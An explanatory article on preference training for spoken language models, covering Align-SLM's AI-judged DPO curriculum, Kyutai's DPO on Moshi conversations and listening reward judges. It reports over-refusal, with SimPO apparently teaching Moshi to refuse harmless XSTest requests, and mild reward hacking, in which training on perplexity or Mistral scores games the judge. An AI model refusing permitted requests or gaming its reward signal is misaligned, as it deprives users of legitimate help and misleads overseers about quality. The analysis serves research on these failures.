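| found that his brother had sailed the week before | 0 | 3 | chosen | left out | rejected |
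| he read it and he read it again | 0.57 | 3 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| the sea was a letter of the morning | 0 | 2 | left out | rejected | rejected |
| green of the seven whose potatoes never | 0 | 1 | rejected | rejected | rejected |

In the first round, the crew continuation has the highest score and the potato continuation the lowest, so they form the pair. The repetitive continuation can only be a rejected example, even though its score of 3 would otherwise have qualified it as chosen. The threshold for a chosen example is low at this stage. In the paper's illustration, a continuation containing the sentence "I have a book you read" gets a 3 and counts as chosen.

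Lin and colleagues call the rising thresholds a curriculum. After each round, the improved model generates new continuations of the prompts, Mistral scores them, and the researchers apply a stricter rule. The table keeps the same five continuations only to show how the rule changes. The sentence about the brother goes from an example to imitate in round 1 to one to avoid in round 3. In round 3, this prompt would yield no pair unless the improved model had produced a continuation that scored 5.

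About 247,000 LibriSpeech recordings yielded 39,566 preference pairs for the 1.3-billion-parameter TWIST model in the first round and 20,942 under the stricter rule in the second. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of pairs rose from 63,107 to 71,944. DPO then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the otherwise frozen model.

### Half the perplexity, worse stories

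Before settling on Mistral's score, the researchers tried a simpler signal. Perplexity measures how badly a text model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here p is the probability that the text model gives each word (strictly, each token) based on everything before it. If a two-word continuation has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, their geometric mean is 0.01 and the perplexity is 100, the same as if each word had been one of 100 equally likely options. Earlier papers on textless models had used perplexity for evaluation. A known flaw of perplexity is that repetitive text is very easy to predict and so scores extremely well. The researchers therefore applied the auto-BLEU limit first, then chose the continuation with the lowest perplexity and rejected the one with the highest.

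The researchers trained one copy of the 1.3B model on each kind of pair. They gave a third copy more next-token training on the same data to show the effect of extra training without comparisons. Three of the tests measure whether a model gives the better of two recordings a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In T-StoryCloze, the recordings are a short story with its real ending and the same story with an ending from another topic. S-StoryCloze uses wrong endings that people wrote to be tempting. sBLIMP pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. GPT-4o also rated transcripts of the models' continuations from 1 to 5.

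| 1.3B model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Mistral score | T-StoryCloze (%) | S-StoryCloze (%) | sBLIMP (%) | GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 114.9 | 1.66 | 69.7 | 52.7 | 56.8 | 1.82 |
| More next-token training | 116.3 | 1.70 | 70.7 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 1.83 |
| DPO on perplexity | 52.1 | 1.88 | 67.7 | 52.6 | 58.9 | 1.85 |
| DPO on Mistral score | 100.5 | 2.17 | 74.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 2.06 |

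Training on perplexity cut perplexity by more than half, but the model became worse at telling which ending belonged to a story. GPT-4o's ratings of its continuations barely changed. Only grammar clearly improved, and Lin and colleagues conclude that perplexity puts too much weight on grammar and too little on relevance. This is probably because a bland, well-formed sentence is easy to predict after almost any prompt, so it can score better than a livelier one that continues the story.

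This is a mild case of reward hacking. The model became better at something that resembles making sense, without resorting to repetition, which decreased slightly. Judged by perplexity alone, the training would have looked like a great success.

The paper gives no error bars for these tests, but the two-point drop on T-StoryCloze is probably real. In *Slamming*, Maimon, Elmakies and Adi (2025) trained similar small models from three random starting points each, and every run scored within half a point of the average for its group of three on that test. The 0.1-point drop on S-StoryCloze is too small to be meaningful.

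Training on comparisons based on Mistral's score raised T-StoryCloze by 4.5 points and barely changed perplexity. Further next-token training raised T-StoryCloze by only one point, so most of the improvement came from the comparisons.

### The larger model

All later experiments used Mistral's score. With the 7B model the gains were bigger.

| | T-StoryCloze (%) | S-StoryCloze (%) | Mistral score | GPT-4o rating | Predicted sound quality |
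|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST 7B | 75.4 | 55.1 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.80 |
| Round 1 | 83.8 | 59.1 | 2.89 | 3.50 | 4.08 |
| Round 2 | 85.6 | 58.2 | 3.22 | 3.56 | 4.09 |
| More data, round 1 | 85.6 | 58.6 | 2.92 | 3.46 | 4.02 |
| More data, round 2 | 86.8 | 61.1 | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.99 |
| Cascade with Llama 2 | 94.8 | 75.7 | – | – | – |
| People | 90.2 | 79.2 | – | – | – |
| Original recordings | – | – | 2.89 | 4.25 | 4.02 |

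On T-StoryCloze, the best version came close to human accuracy and beat Moshi, which scored 83.0% with text to guide it. On S-StoryCloze, where both endings fit the topic, it still scored 18 points below people and nearly 15 below a cascade. The training evidently did much more to keep the model on topic than to teach it what would plausibly happen next.

The additional data were 673,000 recordings from another audiobook collection. They improved the smaller model's scores on every measure of meaning, raising its second-round T-StoryCloze score from 76.1% to 80.0%. The larger model's story scores rose too, but its GPT-4o rating fell from 3.56 to 3.50. Lin and colleagues suggest that LibriSpeech had already provided enough pairs for the larger model. A third round, which they tried only with the 7B model and the original data, improved most measures again but not T-StoryCloze.

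The last row shows that Mistral's score has some of perplexity's weakness. Mistral gave the original audiobook passages an average of 2.89, lower than the 3.22 it gave the trained model's continuations. GPT-4o rated the originals well above the continuations, at 4.25 against 3.56. Since the trained model outscored the originals only with Mistral, the judge used to train it, it has partly learned Mistral's scoring biases. Still, training raised GPT-4o's rating of the continuations from 2.70 to 3.56, so the improvement is not limited to Mistral's scores. GPT-4o is not a fully independent check, though, because it rated the same kind of transcript using a guideline that closely resembled Mistral's.

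### What listeners thought

The team took 100 prompts and had ten people rate each continuation from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, meaning and grammar, telling them to disregard sound quality. Listeners preferred the model after two rounds of training, which averaged 3.73 against 3.48 for TWIST 7B, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.07.

The original recordings averaged only 3.50 after the researchers converted them to tokens and back so that all the audio went through the same vocoder. Lin and colleagues explain that a passage from a novel often depends on earlier pages, which the listeners had not heard, whereas the trained model's continuation follows directly from the three-second prompt. That may be part of the reason. But GPT-4o had no earlier pages either, and its scores for the originals and untrained TWIST differed by more than a point and a half, while the listeners rated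 the two about the same.

The listening test was probably not very sensitive. Crowdworkers rated ten samples in about two minutes, or 12 seconds for each prompt and continuation together. Across samples, their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The test supports the claim that training made the speech more meaningful, but it is poor evidence that the model outdid human authors.

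Sound quality had to be checked separately, because a model could in principle learn to make noises that Whisper happens to transcribe as good sentences. The automatic quality score showed no obvious damage, and for the 7B model it rose from 3.80 to 4.09. Lin and colleagues reason that unclear speech causes transcription errors, which lower the score Mistral gives, so the reward indirectly favours clear speech. However, a reward based on a recogniser had flattened the voice of the Korean call-centre model. That risk was smaller for TWIST, because its tokens carry little intonation and training did not change the vocoder.

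### Reinforcement learning from a stored file

The paper's full title refers to reinforcement learning, although Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as "RL-free". Both labels are defensible, since DPO pursues the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the model here learned from stored preference pairs. Lin and colleagues considered it infeasible to score samples during training, because each one would have to go through the vocoder, Whisper and Mistral before the model could learn from it.

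The curriculum makes up for some of this, since each new round uses samples from the improved model. In text, how often the samples are refreshed matters a great deal. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied the interval. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons. After training on stored answers, it won 53.2%, compared with 83.1% when the answers were refreshed at every update and 81.6% when they were refreshed every ten updates. Training with GRPO instead gave 75.2%.

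On LibriSpeech, Align-SLM trains for 100,000 updates in a round, all on the same stored pairs. If speech models respond as text models do, refreshing the pairs more often would have brought larger gains without requiring scoring at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, refreshing them every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update.

Live scoring is easier when the model answers in text, because it needs no vocoder to generate speech and no recogniser to check it. *Voxtral* (2025), a report on a speech-input model from the French company Mistral, describes how the model's developers sampled two answers at a time during training, replaced the user's audio with a transcript and had a text reward model rank the answers. This online DPO improved the answers more than offline DPO did.

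### Pairs without a judge, and a judge for dialogue

Maimon and colleagues also used DPO on a textless model, but without an AI judge. They built their preference pairs from SWAG, a text dataset that gives the start of a scene with one sensible ending and several wrong ones. They used a speech synthesiser to turn the texts into recordings in four voices, then made 47,000 pairs with the sensible ending as the chosen recording and a wrong ending as the rejected one. They trained a 358-million-parameter model for one day on one GPU, and the final half hour, spent on DPO, raised its T-StoryCloze score from 78.0% to 82.0%. Align-SLM's 1.3-billion-parameter model had reached 80.0% using 64 much larger GPUs.

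That comparison makes the method that needs less computation look better than it is. Most of its lead came from better pretraining, and DPO added 4 points, while Align-SLM's two rounds had added about 10. The DPO training also resembled T-StoryCloze, which tests the same choice between a right and a wrong ending. After DPO, the model began to repeat itself, which the researchers countered with a penalty on repeated tokens when it speaks. Ready-made pairs don't include the model's own mistakes, whereas Align-SLM's rejected examples include its own repetitive speech, and its repetition fell. Even so, Maimon and colleagues estimate that Align-SLM processed about 158 billion tokens in preference training, counting repeats, compared with 5 million for their method, so a lot of Align-SLM's computation may have been unnecessary.

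Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, applied the judging method to a spoken dialogue model. Their model drafts a text reply before speaking, so the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, can read the draft without a vocoder or speech recogniser. Training on 51,100 pairs cut the share of low-scoring replies from 10.2% to 7.1%, though some replies became "overly safe or generic".

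### What a transcript leaves out

Mistral cannot distinguish a lively reading from a monotone one, or a joke from a threat, when the words are the same. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only for meaning, not for speaking style, prosody or other paralinguistic cues. Judges given the audio can use some of those cues.

The transcript can also be wrong. If Whisper turns a mumbled word into a sensible one, the model gets credit for speech that a listener would not have understood. A good continuation loses points if Whisper transcribes a clear word incorrectly. These errors matter most when a single word, such as "not", changes the meaning.

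Textless models are most useful for languages without a writing system, but these languages have no transcripts to judge. Lin and colleagues propose translating the speech into a widely written language and judging the translation, but they trained and tested only in English.

### Coherence without a test for harm

Mistral's instructions don't mention harm, so a fluent, relevant continuation of a scene in which someone mixes a poison could earn a 5, as could a racist speech by a racist character. The tests measure vocabulary, grammar, story coherence, meaning and sound quality, and no published number shows whether Align-SLM made TWIST more harmful, less harmful or neither. This matters less for TWIST, which only continues audiobooks and doesn't advise anyone, but the same instructions could do damage if used to train a spoken dialogue model.

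Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house unseen, and the model produces three replies. One gives clear tips and scores 5 for coherence, one refuses politely and scores 4, and one is babble and scores 1. Align-SLM's first-round rule would pair the tips with the babble and train the model to prefer the tips.

The pipeline would need little change. A text model could also score each transcript for safety, say from 0 to 1, and a reply would have to pass both the coherence and safety thresholds to be chosen. If the tips score 0.1 for safety, the refusal 0.9 and the babble 1, the babble would rank highest on safety alone, but only the refusal passes both thresholds. The tips become a rejected example despite their perfect coherence.

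Some existing AI judges produce such a score. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) made 24,000 variants of 100 harmless spoken dialogues, each with one turn replaced by unsafe content of a set type and severity. Several models rated the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1, some using only the transcript. People who judged a sample with both sound and text recognised 97% of the unsafe dialogues but also flagged about 15% of the safe ones. An AI judge with that false-alarm rate would put many harmless replies on the rejected side of preference pairs, and the model being trained could learn to refuse too much.

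The prompts would also have to change. Audiobook openings rarely lead to dangerous answers, and a model can't learn about safety from a prompt whose five continuations are all safe. Real conversations are better material. Kyutai's researchers used transcripts of them, with a text model as judge, to train Moshi for both safety and coherence.

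## Learning from live conversations, and what it did for safety

In 2024, the year of Align-SLM, the survey *WavChat* called research on preference optimization for spoken dialogue models "virtually absent". In 2025, Wu and colleagues applied preference optimization to Moshi, using its own conversations with users. Kyutai admits in slides about Moshi that the model replied too quickly, stayed silent or missed the point.

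### From a conversation to a preference pair

Kyutai let many people talk to Moshi about whatever they liked, asking only that they share no personal information. Whisper transcribed the users' speech and timestamped each word. The researchers then discarded the users' audio, kept Moshi's, and removed transcripts with repeated recognition errors.

Mistral Large 2, a text model, read the transcripts and scored each of Moshi's replies from 0 to 4. It judged helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, obedience to instructions and tone, and whether Moshi interrupted the user or failed to answer. Because a text model can't reliably compare timestamps, a program also searched for interruptions and long silences.

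A reply with a low score became the rejected side of a pair, and the preferred side depended on the fault:

- If the content was bad, Mistral wrote a new reply or corrected the old one with as few changes as possible. In the prompt's own example, "There are 17 ounces in a pound" becomes "There are 16 ounces in a pound."
- If Moshi had interrupted, the preferred version started after the user had finished. It kept Moshi's words if they were adequate.
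- If Moshi had stayed silent, the silence was the rejected side and Mistral wrote the missing answer.

Mistral was instructed to write short, informal and cheerful replies. The instructions described the faults found in the original but gave no rules for harmful requests, so any refusals Mistral wrote came mostly from its earlier training.

A text-to-speech model then turned the text back into audio. It used a synthetic voice for the users' turns, keeping each word's original timing, and Moshi's voice for Mistral's replies.

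This produced 154,301 pairs, no two of which were built on overlapping stretches of conversation. Of these, 57% had only a timing fault, 20% had only a content fault and 23% had both. Silence made up 82% of the timing-only faults. A larger set, which could take a second bad reply from the same conversation, had 283,740 pairs, 13,953 of them reserved for validation. The final mix had 93,490 pairs, and a larger share of them, 73%, had a content fault. The paper's percentages imply that silence was the only fault in about 9,000 pairs in the final mix, compared with 72,223 in the set without overlaps.

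### Comparing only the words

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can count for more than a short one simply because it has more tokens. Wu and colleagues used a length-normalized version, DPO-LN, which divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length:

$$L_{\text{DPO-LN}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{r_w}{n_w} - \frac{r_l}{n_l}\right)\right)$$

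Here r_w and r_l are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, as before, and n_w and n_l are their lengths. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of +2, the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-ratio of −3, and β is 0.3. Ordinary DPO gives a margin of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. DPO-LN gives a margin of 0.3 × (0.02 + 0.15) = 0.051 and a loss of 0.67, barely below the starting value of 0.69. At the same β, DPO-LN therefore keeps pushing the model towards the preferred answer long after the push from ordinary DPO would have weakened.

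The log-ratios cover only Moshi's text stream. The model still receives the audio as context, but the loss does not include the probabilities of the audio tokens. Early experiments that included both streams were unstable. There are far too many possible ways of pronouncing the words to add up all their probabilities instead.

The text stream is still enough to teach timing, because it contains filler tokens whenever Moshi isn't pronouncing a word. When Moshi interrupts, the rejected text stream has words at steps where the preferred one has filler.

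To compare the options, the researchers gave Moshi spoken questions and transcribed its answers. They tested its knowledge with three sets of factual questions. To test its safety, they used ALERT, a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. A classifier, WildGuard, judged whether the model had refused or complied. An answer counted as correct if the model refused a harmful request or complied with a harmless one.

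| Training loss | Factual questions (%) | ALERT (%) | XSTest (%) | Safety average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.1 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 70.9 |
| Preferences on text only | 39.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| Separate preference losses on text and audio | 35.3 | 81.6 | 58.2 | 69.9 |
| One preference loss on text and audio together | 35.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 69.7 |
| Preferences on text, imitation on audio | 34.3 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 78.3 |

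Adding audio tokens to the comparison wiped out the gains and left Moshi slightly worse than before on both averages. Wu and colleagues suggest that the audio tokens carried no useful preference because the preferred answers had better words or timing but not necessarily better sound. Having eight audio codes for each text token may also matter, because irrelevant acoustic differences can easily outweigh the words. Défossez and colleagues avoided this in Moshi's original training by giving the text token as much weight as all the audio codes together, but Wu and colleagues mention no such weighting in their preference paper.

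Training the model to imitate the preferred audio gave the highest safety average in this comparison but the lowest score on factual questions, so evidently a method that teaches a model to refuse well may not teach it to answer correctly.

### Choosing an algorithm

The researchers tried two other preference methods on the final mix. SimPO drops the frozen copy of the model and compares the average probabilities of the two answers directly. APO-Zero raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, instead of only widening the gap between them. The last column of the table gives "replay length", the number of words Moshi produces before it reaches 20 filler tokens. Those tokens last 1.6 seconds, so replay length roughly measures how much Moshi says before it pauses.

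| Method | Factual questions (%) | ALERT (%) | XSTest (%) | Safety average (%) | Replay length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.1 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Ordinary DPO | 36.2 | 83.2 | 67.6 | 75.4 | 24.1 |
| DPO-LN, β = 0.3 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 51.4 |
| DPO-LN, β = 2.0 | 38.2 | 85.9 | 72.7 | 79.3 | 34.5 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 73.1 | 41.9 |
| APO-Zero | 39.0 | 85.6 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 54.1 |

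Wu and colleagues chose DPO-LN with a β of 0.3, which scored best on factual questions. A β of 2.0 scored one point lower on those questions, but it gave the highest safety score in the paper and much shorter replies. This fits the arithmetic above, since a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

SimPO did better than the chosen method on ALERT, where refusing is always right, but scored below the untrained model on XSTest. Most likely, it taught Moshi to refuse more requests of every kind. Ordinary DPO barely changed the factual score but raised safety by 4.5 points.

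### Where did the safety gain come from?

Scores on ALERT rose in 31 of the 32 categories, with relative gains of 24% for kidnapping and 17% for suicide. The score for illegal drugs fell by 1%. Illegal drugs and cannabis had the lowest scores after training.

The researchers also trained Moshi on each kind of pair separately, and the results don't fit the explanation that it improved by learning from corrected versions of its unsafe replies.

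| Fault in the rejected reply | Pairs | Factual questions (%) | ALERT (%) | XSTest (%) | Safety average (%) | Replay length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 36.1 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 79.9 | 55.4 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruption only | 16,177 | 37.2 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Silence only | 72,223 | 39.4 | 84.5 | 69.8 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
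| Interruption or silence | 88,400 | 39.6 | 84.3 | 68.9 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
| All kinds | 154,301 | 39.8 | 84.2 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

The content pairs lowered the safety average by 3.2 points, even though they include the corrections of unsafe replies. The silence pairs raised it by 6.3 points, although a rejected silence contains nothing harmful.

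The content pairs hurt only the XSTest score, which is hard to interpret. In its original text form, XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. A model that complied with every request would get 250 of the 450 right, or 55.6%. A model that refused 80% of the harmful requests and answered only 36% of the harmless ones would get the same score. *WildGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the classifier, gives an example of such over-refusal in which a model declines to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

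Wu and colleagues don't report separate results for XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts. If Moshi refused XSTest's harmful prompts as often as it refused ALERT's, then it answered about 47% of the harmless ones before training, 36% after the content pairs and 58% after the silence pairs. On that assumption, the content pairs made Moshi more likely to refuse harmless prompts, not more dangerous, and much of the "safety" gain from the silence pairs came from fewer needless refusals. The assumption may be wrong, because XSTest's harmful prompts differ from ALERT's. But it fits the way replies were judged, because Mistral may never have been told to penalize needless refusals. The paper says the tone criterion covers replies so defensive that they lead to frequent refusals, but the prompt, as the paper describes it, only covers whether the reply is lively and not tired.

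There are several possible explanations for the pattern, all of them hypotheses.

Moshi may have failed many of the safety questions by staying silent or saying nothing that amounted to an answer. A silent model can't refuse a harmful request aloud or answer a harmless one. Training it to respond would then improve both scores without changing which requests it treats as harmful. The paper doesn't explain how WildGuard classifies an empty transcript, so some of the gain could also come from the scoring.

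More speech does not fully explain the gain in safety, though. Ordinary DPO raised the safety average to 75.4% with a replay length of 24.1, hardly more than before training. Among the values of β tried for DPO-LN, the one with the shortest replies was also the safest. However, replay length is a crude measure, and a model could answer more often without giving longer answers.

Moshi may instead have learned to answer as Mistral does. Mistral wrote the answer in every silence pair, and some users had presumably asked for something harmful before Moshi fell silent, so a refusal would have been the obvious answer. But Mistral also wrote the preferred replies in the content pairs, and those didn't help, possibly because the two sides of a content pair differ so little. When Mistral changes 17 ounces to 16, only one number differs, and DPO can widen the margin between the two sentences while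 making both less likely. In a silence pair, the alternative to Mistral's reply is a run of filler, so training can favour the reply as a whole.

The number of pairs may matter too. There were 2.4 times as many silence pairs as content pairs, and the model trained on each set once, so it got 2.4 times as many updates from the silence pairs. But the interruption set was the smallest of all and still raised ALERT by 3.1 points, which the content pairs did not do. Chance also plays some part, because the paper reports one run for each mix, and with 450 prompts the sampling error on an XSTest score is about two points. Chance could explain the gap between the content and interruption pairs, but hardly the 14-point gap between content and silence.

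The final mix reached 77.8% with only about 9,000 pairs about silence alone. Content pairs and interruption pairs had not raised the average by themselves, so the gain must come from those few silence pairs, from pairs with both kinds of fault, or from the combination. Nobody trained Moshi on only the pairs with both kinds of fault.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the two main explanations. It would train one copy of Moshi on the silence pairs, excluding any in which the user asked for something harmful or Mistral refused, and another on a random sample of the full silence set of the same size. If both become equally safe, Moshi mainly needed to learn to reply. If only the second becomes safe, it was copying Mistral's refusals. A third copy, trained on the same number of content pairs, would show how much quantity matters. Each version would need several runs, with separate counts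 of silences, refusals and harmful answers for the two halves of XSTest.

Later work from Kyutai suggests that training in conversational timing can raise or lower a model's safety. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve timing and relevance. Safety scores rose or fell depending on the model and on whose conversations were used to train it.

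All the safety scores in Wu and colleagues' paper come from transcripts, so Moshi's tone of voice had no effect on them.

### Longer answers and a second voice

Preference training made Moshi much more talkative. Replay length rose from 20.8 words to 51.4 with the final mix, and to 88.5 with the silence pairs alone, which repeatedly train the model to prefer speaking over staying silent. Wu and colleagues describe this as a faster, "runaway" rate of speech. To control it, they reduced the share of silence pairs in the final mix, with almost no loss on the other measures.

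Some side effects didn't show up in the scores. After training on content pairs alone, Moshi sometimes made noises when the user was silent. The researchers found that their validation metrics didn't always predict what the model was like to talk to, so they also talked to it to look for problems.

They then used the same pairs to train a second version of Moshi, which has the same architecture but a slightly different voice. This version was less safe before the training. Its safety average rose 11 points, from 66.2% to 77.2%, while its score on factual questions rose only one point. Replay length rose from 19.3 to 91.3, a far larger increase than for the original voice.

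Training also made the second voice's pronunciation worse. The researchers compared the text each model generated with a transcript of what it said aloud. After training, the word error rate fell from 5.70% to 4.89% for the original voice but rose from 3.78% to 5.88% for the second. The loss covers only text, but the model predicts that text from a context that includes earlier audio, which in these pairs was in the wrong voice. Early experiments suggested that training could break down completely with a very different voice. Preference data from one speaking model therefore transfers only partly to another, even when the voice is the only difference between them, a problem that text chatbots don't have.

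### What people thought

The automatic tests consist of single questions, so Kyutai also had fluent English speakers talk to the model from before and after training to see how it held up in conversation. Kyutai gave the speakers safe and unsafe topics and let them press the model if it refused. Each conversation lasted between 30 seconds and a little over two minutes, for a total of four hours with each version. The researchers set the trained model's "padding multiplier" to 2 for these conversations, which presumably slows the model down by making filler tokens more likely. People were therefore rating a version whose talkativeness the researchers had already adjusted by hand.

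A separate group then read the transcripts and rated each conversation from 0 to 4 for coherence, engagement, and relevance and helpfulness. The analysis used 99 conversations per version. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained model scored higher on all three. At around 90 and 120 seconds it was still more engaging, but the results for coherence and relevance were mixed. Wu and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the training data, which consist mostly of corrections to the first bad reply in a conversation and so include few examples from later on.

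The raters also marked unsafe sentences, but the paper gives no totals. Those totals would have been the only evidence on whether Moshi keeps refusing when a user persists. *MTR-DuplexBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a test of something similar. The test draws on 520 harmful spoken requests and runs for ten rounds. In one condition, the user interrupts the model in every round.

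The raters read the conversations but didn't hear them, so they couldn't object to an unpleasant voice or a badly judged tone. They had timestamps, but a 0.8-second overlap seems much less rude when read as a number than when heard. The paper acknowledges that its evaluation may under-represent sound and prosody, and suggests listening tests.

### Discarding the users' voices

The researchers replaced users' voices to protect their privacy. A recording can identify a person even if the words don't, and it may reveal age, health or mood. The paper doesn't name the service that supplied its conversations, but Kyutai did have a public demo. According to the demo's *Privacy Policy* (2024), the company processed users' voices only to produce a recording that they could download, and kept it for 30 days.

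Deleting the audio doesn't make a conversation anonymous, because people say names, addresses and secrets aloud, and these remain in the transcript. Wu and colleagues relied on asking users not to share such things. The demo's terms required users to agree to something similar, but people can easily forget a rule like that in a relaxed conversation.

The synthetic replacement keeps the words, pauses and rhythm but loses the speaker's identity and the finer details of prosody. The pairs can therefore teach Moshi to refuse a request because of its content, but not because of who is asking or what state they are in.

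Synthetic speech is also cleaner than speech recorded on a laptop microphone in a kitchen. In Moshi's earlier instruction training, Défossez and colleagues varied the volume of the synthetic user's voice and added noise, reverberation and an echo of Moshi's own speech. The preference paper describes no such step, and it leaves the question of how much real audio would have helped to future work.

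There are two ways to get real voices without keeping recordings that users never agreed to share. One is to ask people for them. In the *Privacy Policy* for its later voice donation project, Kyutai promises to delete a voice from the dataset on request, but admits that it has limited means of enforcing its rules once a voice is public. It advises anyone worried about imitation not to consent. The other way is to use existing recordings of people talking to each other, as Ohashi and colleagues did. These contain real hesitation, laughter and background noise, but people rarely ask a friend on the phone the things they ask a chatbot.

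## AI judges and reward models that listen

The AI judges in Align-SLM and in Kyutai's work on Moshi only read transcripts. If a user has failed a driving test for the fourth time and a model replies, "Oh, you poor thing, that must be so hard for you," the reply is comforting in a warm voice but insulting in a mocking one. A transcript judge can't tell the two versions apart, and better instructions won't change that. A good judge that receives the audio will score the mocking version lower, so it must disagree with the transcript judge about at least one of the recordings.

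If listening judges work, they could replace human listeners in training. The argument for replacing them has five premises:

- Listeners agree with one another well enough that there is a preference to copy.
- A judge can be fast enough to score fresh replies during training.
- The judge bases its scores on the voice and does not guess from the words.
- It ranks several replies to the same prompt as listeners would, since training compares replies in this way.
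- It stays accurate when a model is being trained to raise its scores.

### How far listeners agree

How much people agree depends on what they are judging. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) asked six people which of two recordings better fitted an instruction, such as to whisper or to sound elderly, or whether they tied. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 overall but 0.37 for the speaker's age. Such low agreement is a poor basis for any judge that has to decide whether a voice belongs to a child.

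*SpeechCritic* (2026) argues that 70% accuracy for a judge means something different when people disagree a lot among themselves. The score also depends on whether the judge is compared with individual annotators or with their majority. In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), an AI judge agreed with individual annotators between 65% and 73% of the time on six qualities of speech, and with their majority between 66% and 82% of the time. Partial credit for ties inflates these percentages. A judge gets a full point for matching the human choice and half a point when either the judge or the human, but not both, calls a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%.

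### ParaS2S: a slow judge and its fast copy

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from sentences whose words do not reveal the speaker's state. For example, "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house" calls for shared enthusiasm if the speaker is happy and for sympathy if the speaker is angry. A model that ignores tone often scores 5 for one version and 1 for the other, for an average of 3.

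The researchers first tried gpt-audio, an OpenAI model that takes in sound, as the judge, but it often inferred the emotion from the words instead of the voice. In their own judge, Whisper transcribes the user and the reply, and other models label the user's age, gender, emotion and sarcasm. These models learned from sentences that were each recorded in several styles, so the words didn't reveal the right label. Another model describes the tone of the reply in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 then reads the transcripts, labels and description and gives a score from 1 to 5.

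This judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.62 for gpt-audio. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the judge had the correct labels for the user's voice instead of predicted ones. However, it was still 0.76 with those correct labels and no information about how the reply sounded. Most of the benefit came from knowing how the user felt, which helps decide what to say. The test is much weaker evidence that the judge can tell whether the model said it in the right voice.

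Each judgement requires several models and several calls to GPT-4.1, and each training step needed 256 judgements. Yang and colleagues therefore made a faster copy and trained the model Kimi-Audio with it:

1. **Warm-up.** Existing spoken dialogue models give similar replies to both tones, so their scores are uniformly low and GRPO has nothing good to reinforce. SFT on synthesised example replies taught Kimi-Audio to respond to tone at least some of the time.
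2. **Scoring.** The warmed-up model produced 32 replies to each of up to 10,000 prompts, and the slow judge scored them, about 320,000 in all.
3. **Distillation.** Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes in audio, learned to predict those scores directly from recordings of the user and the reply. It became the reward model.
4. **GRPO.** Kimi-Audio answered each new prompt eight times, and the reward model scored the answers. The prompts needed no labels or example replies.

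Kimi-Audio's benchmark score rose from 2.35 to 3.96 with SFT and to 4.38 with GRPO. Gemini scored 3.55, and a cascade that ignored the user's tone scored 3.18. On real recordings, the untrained Kimi-Audio scored 1.27, far below the cascade's 3.49, so it must have had some fault besides ignoring tone. GRPO's gain over SFT is therefore a fairer measure of what the judge contributed than its gain over the untrained model. Reinforcement learning also needed fewer demonstrations. After a warm-up on 20 hours of them, the GRPO model beat one trained by SFT alone on 100 hours. After a warm-up on only five hours, GRPO brought no improvement, because the model produced too few good replies to train a reliable reward model.

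The benchmark's judge and the judge that supplied the reward both use GPT-4.1 and the same tone descriptions, and they differ mainly in whether they have the correct labels for the user's voice. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the judge's preferences, though ParaS2S also reports an improvement of more than 10% over SFT in human ratings. The paper shows that a listening judge can be made fast enough for training, though how good such a judge can become depends on the examples it learns from.

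### Manufactured preferences

People have marked the better of two spoken replies in very few recordings, so *SageLM* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic comparisons. Seven speech synthesisers read aloud written answers that GPT-4 had already rated. Other pairs test the voice itself, with one recording that has the requested emotion, gender or cartoon voice and another that usually does not. The collection, SpeechFeedback, has 324,774 comparisons, but only 4,270 of the training examples concern the voice.

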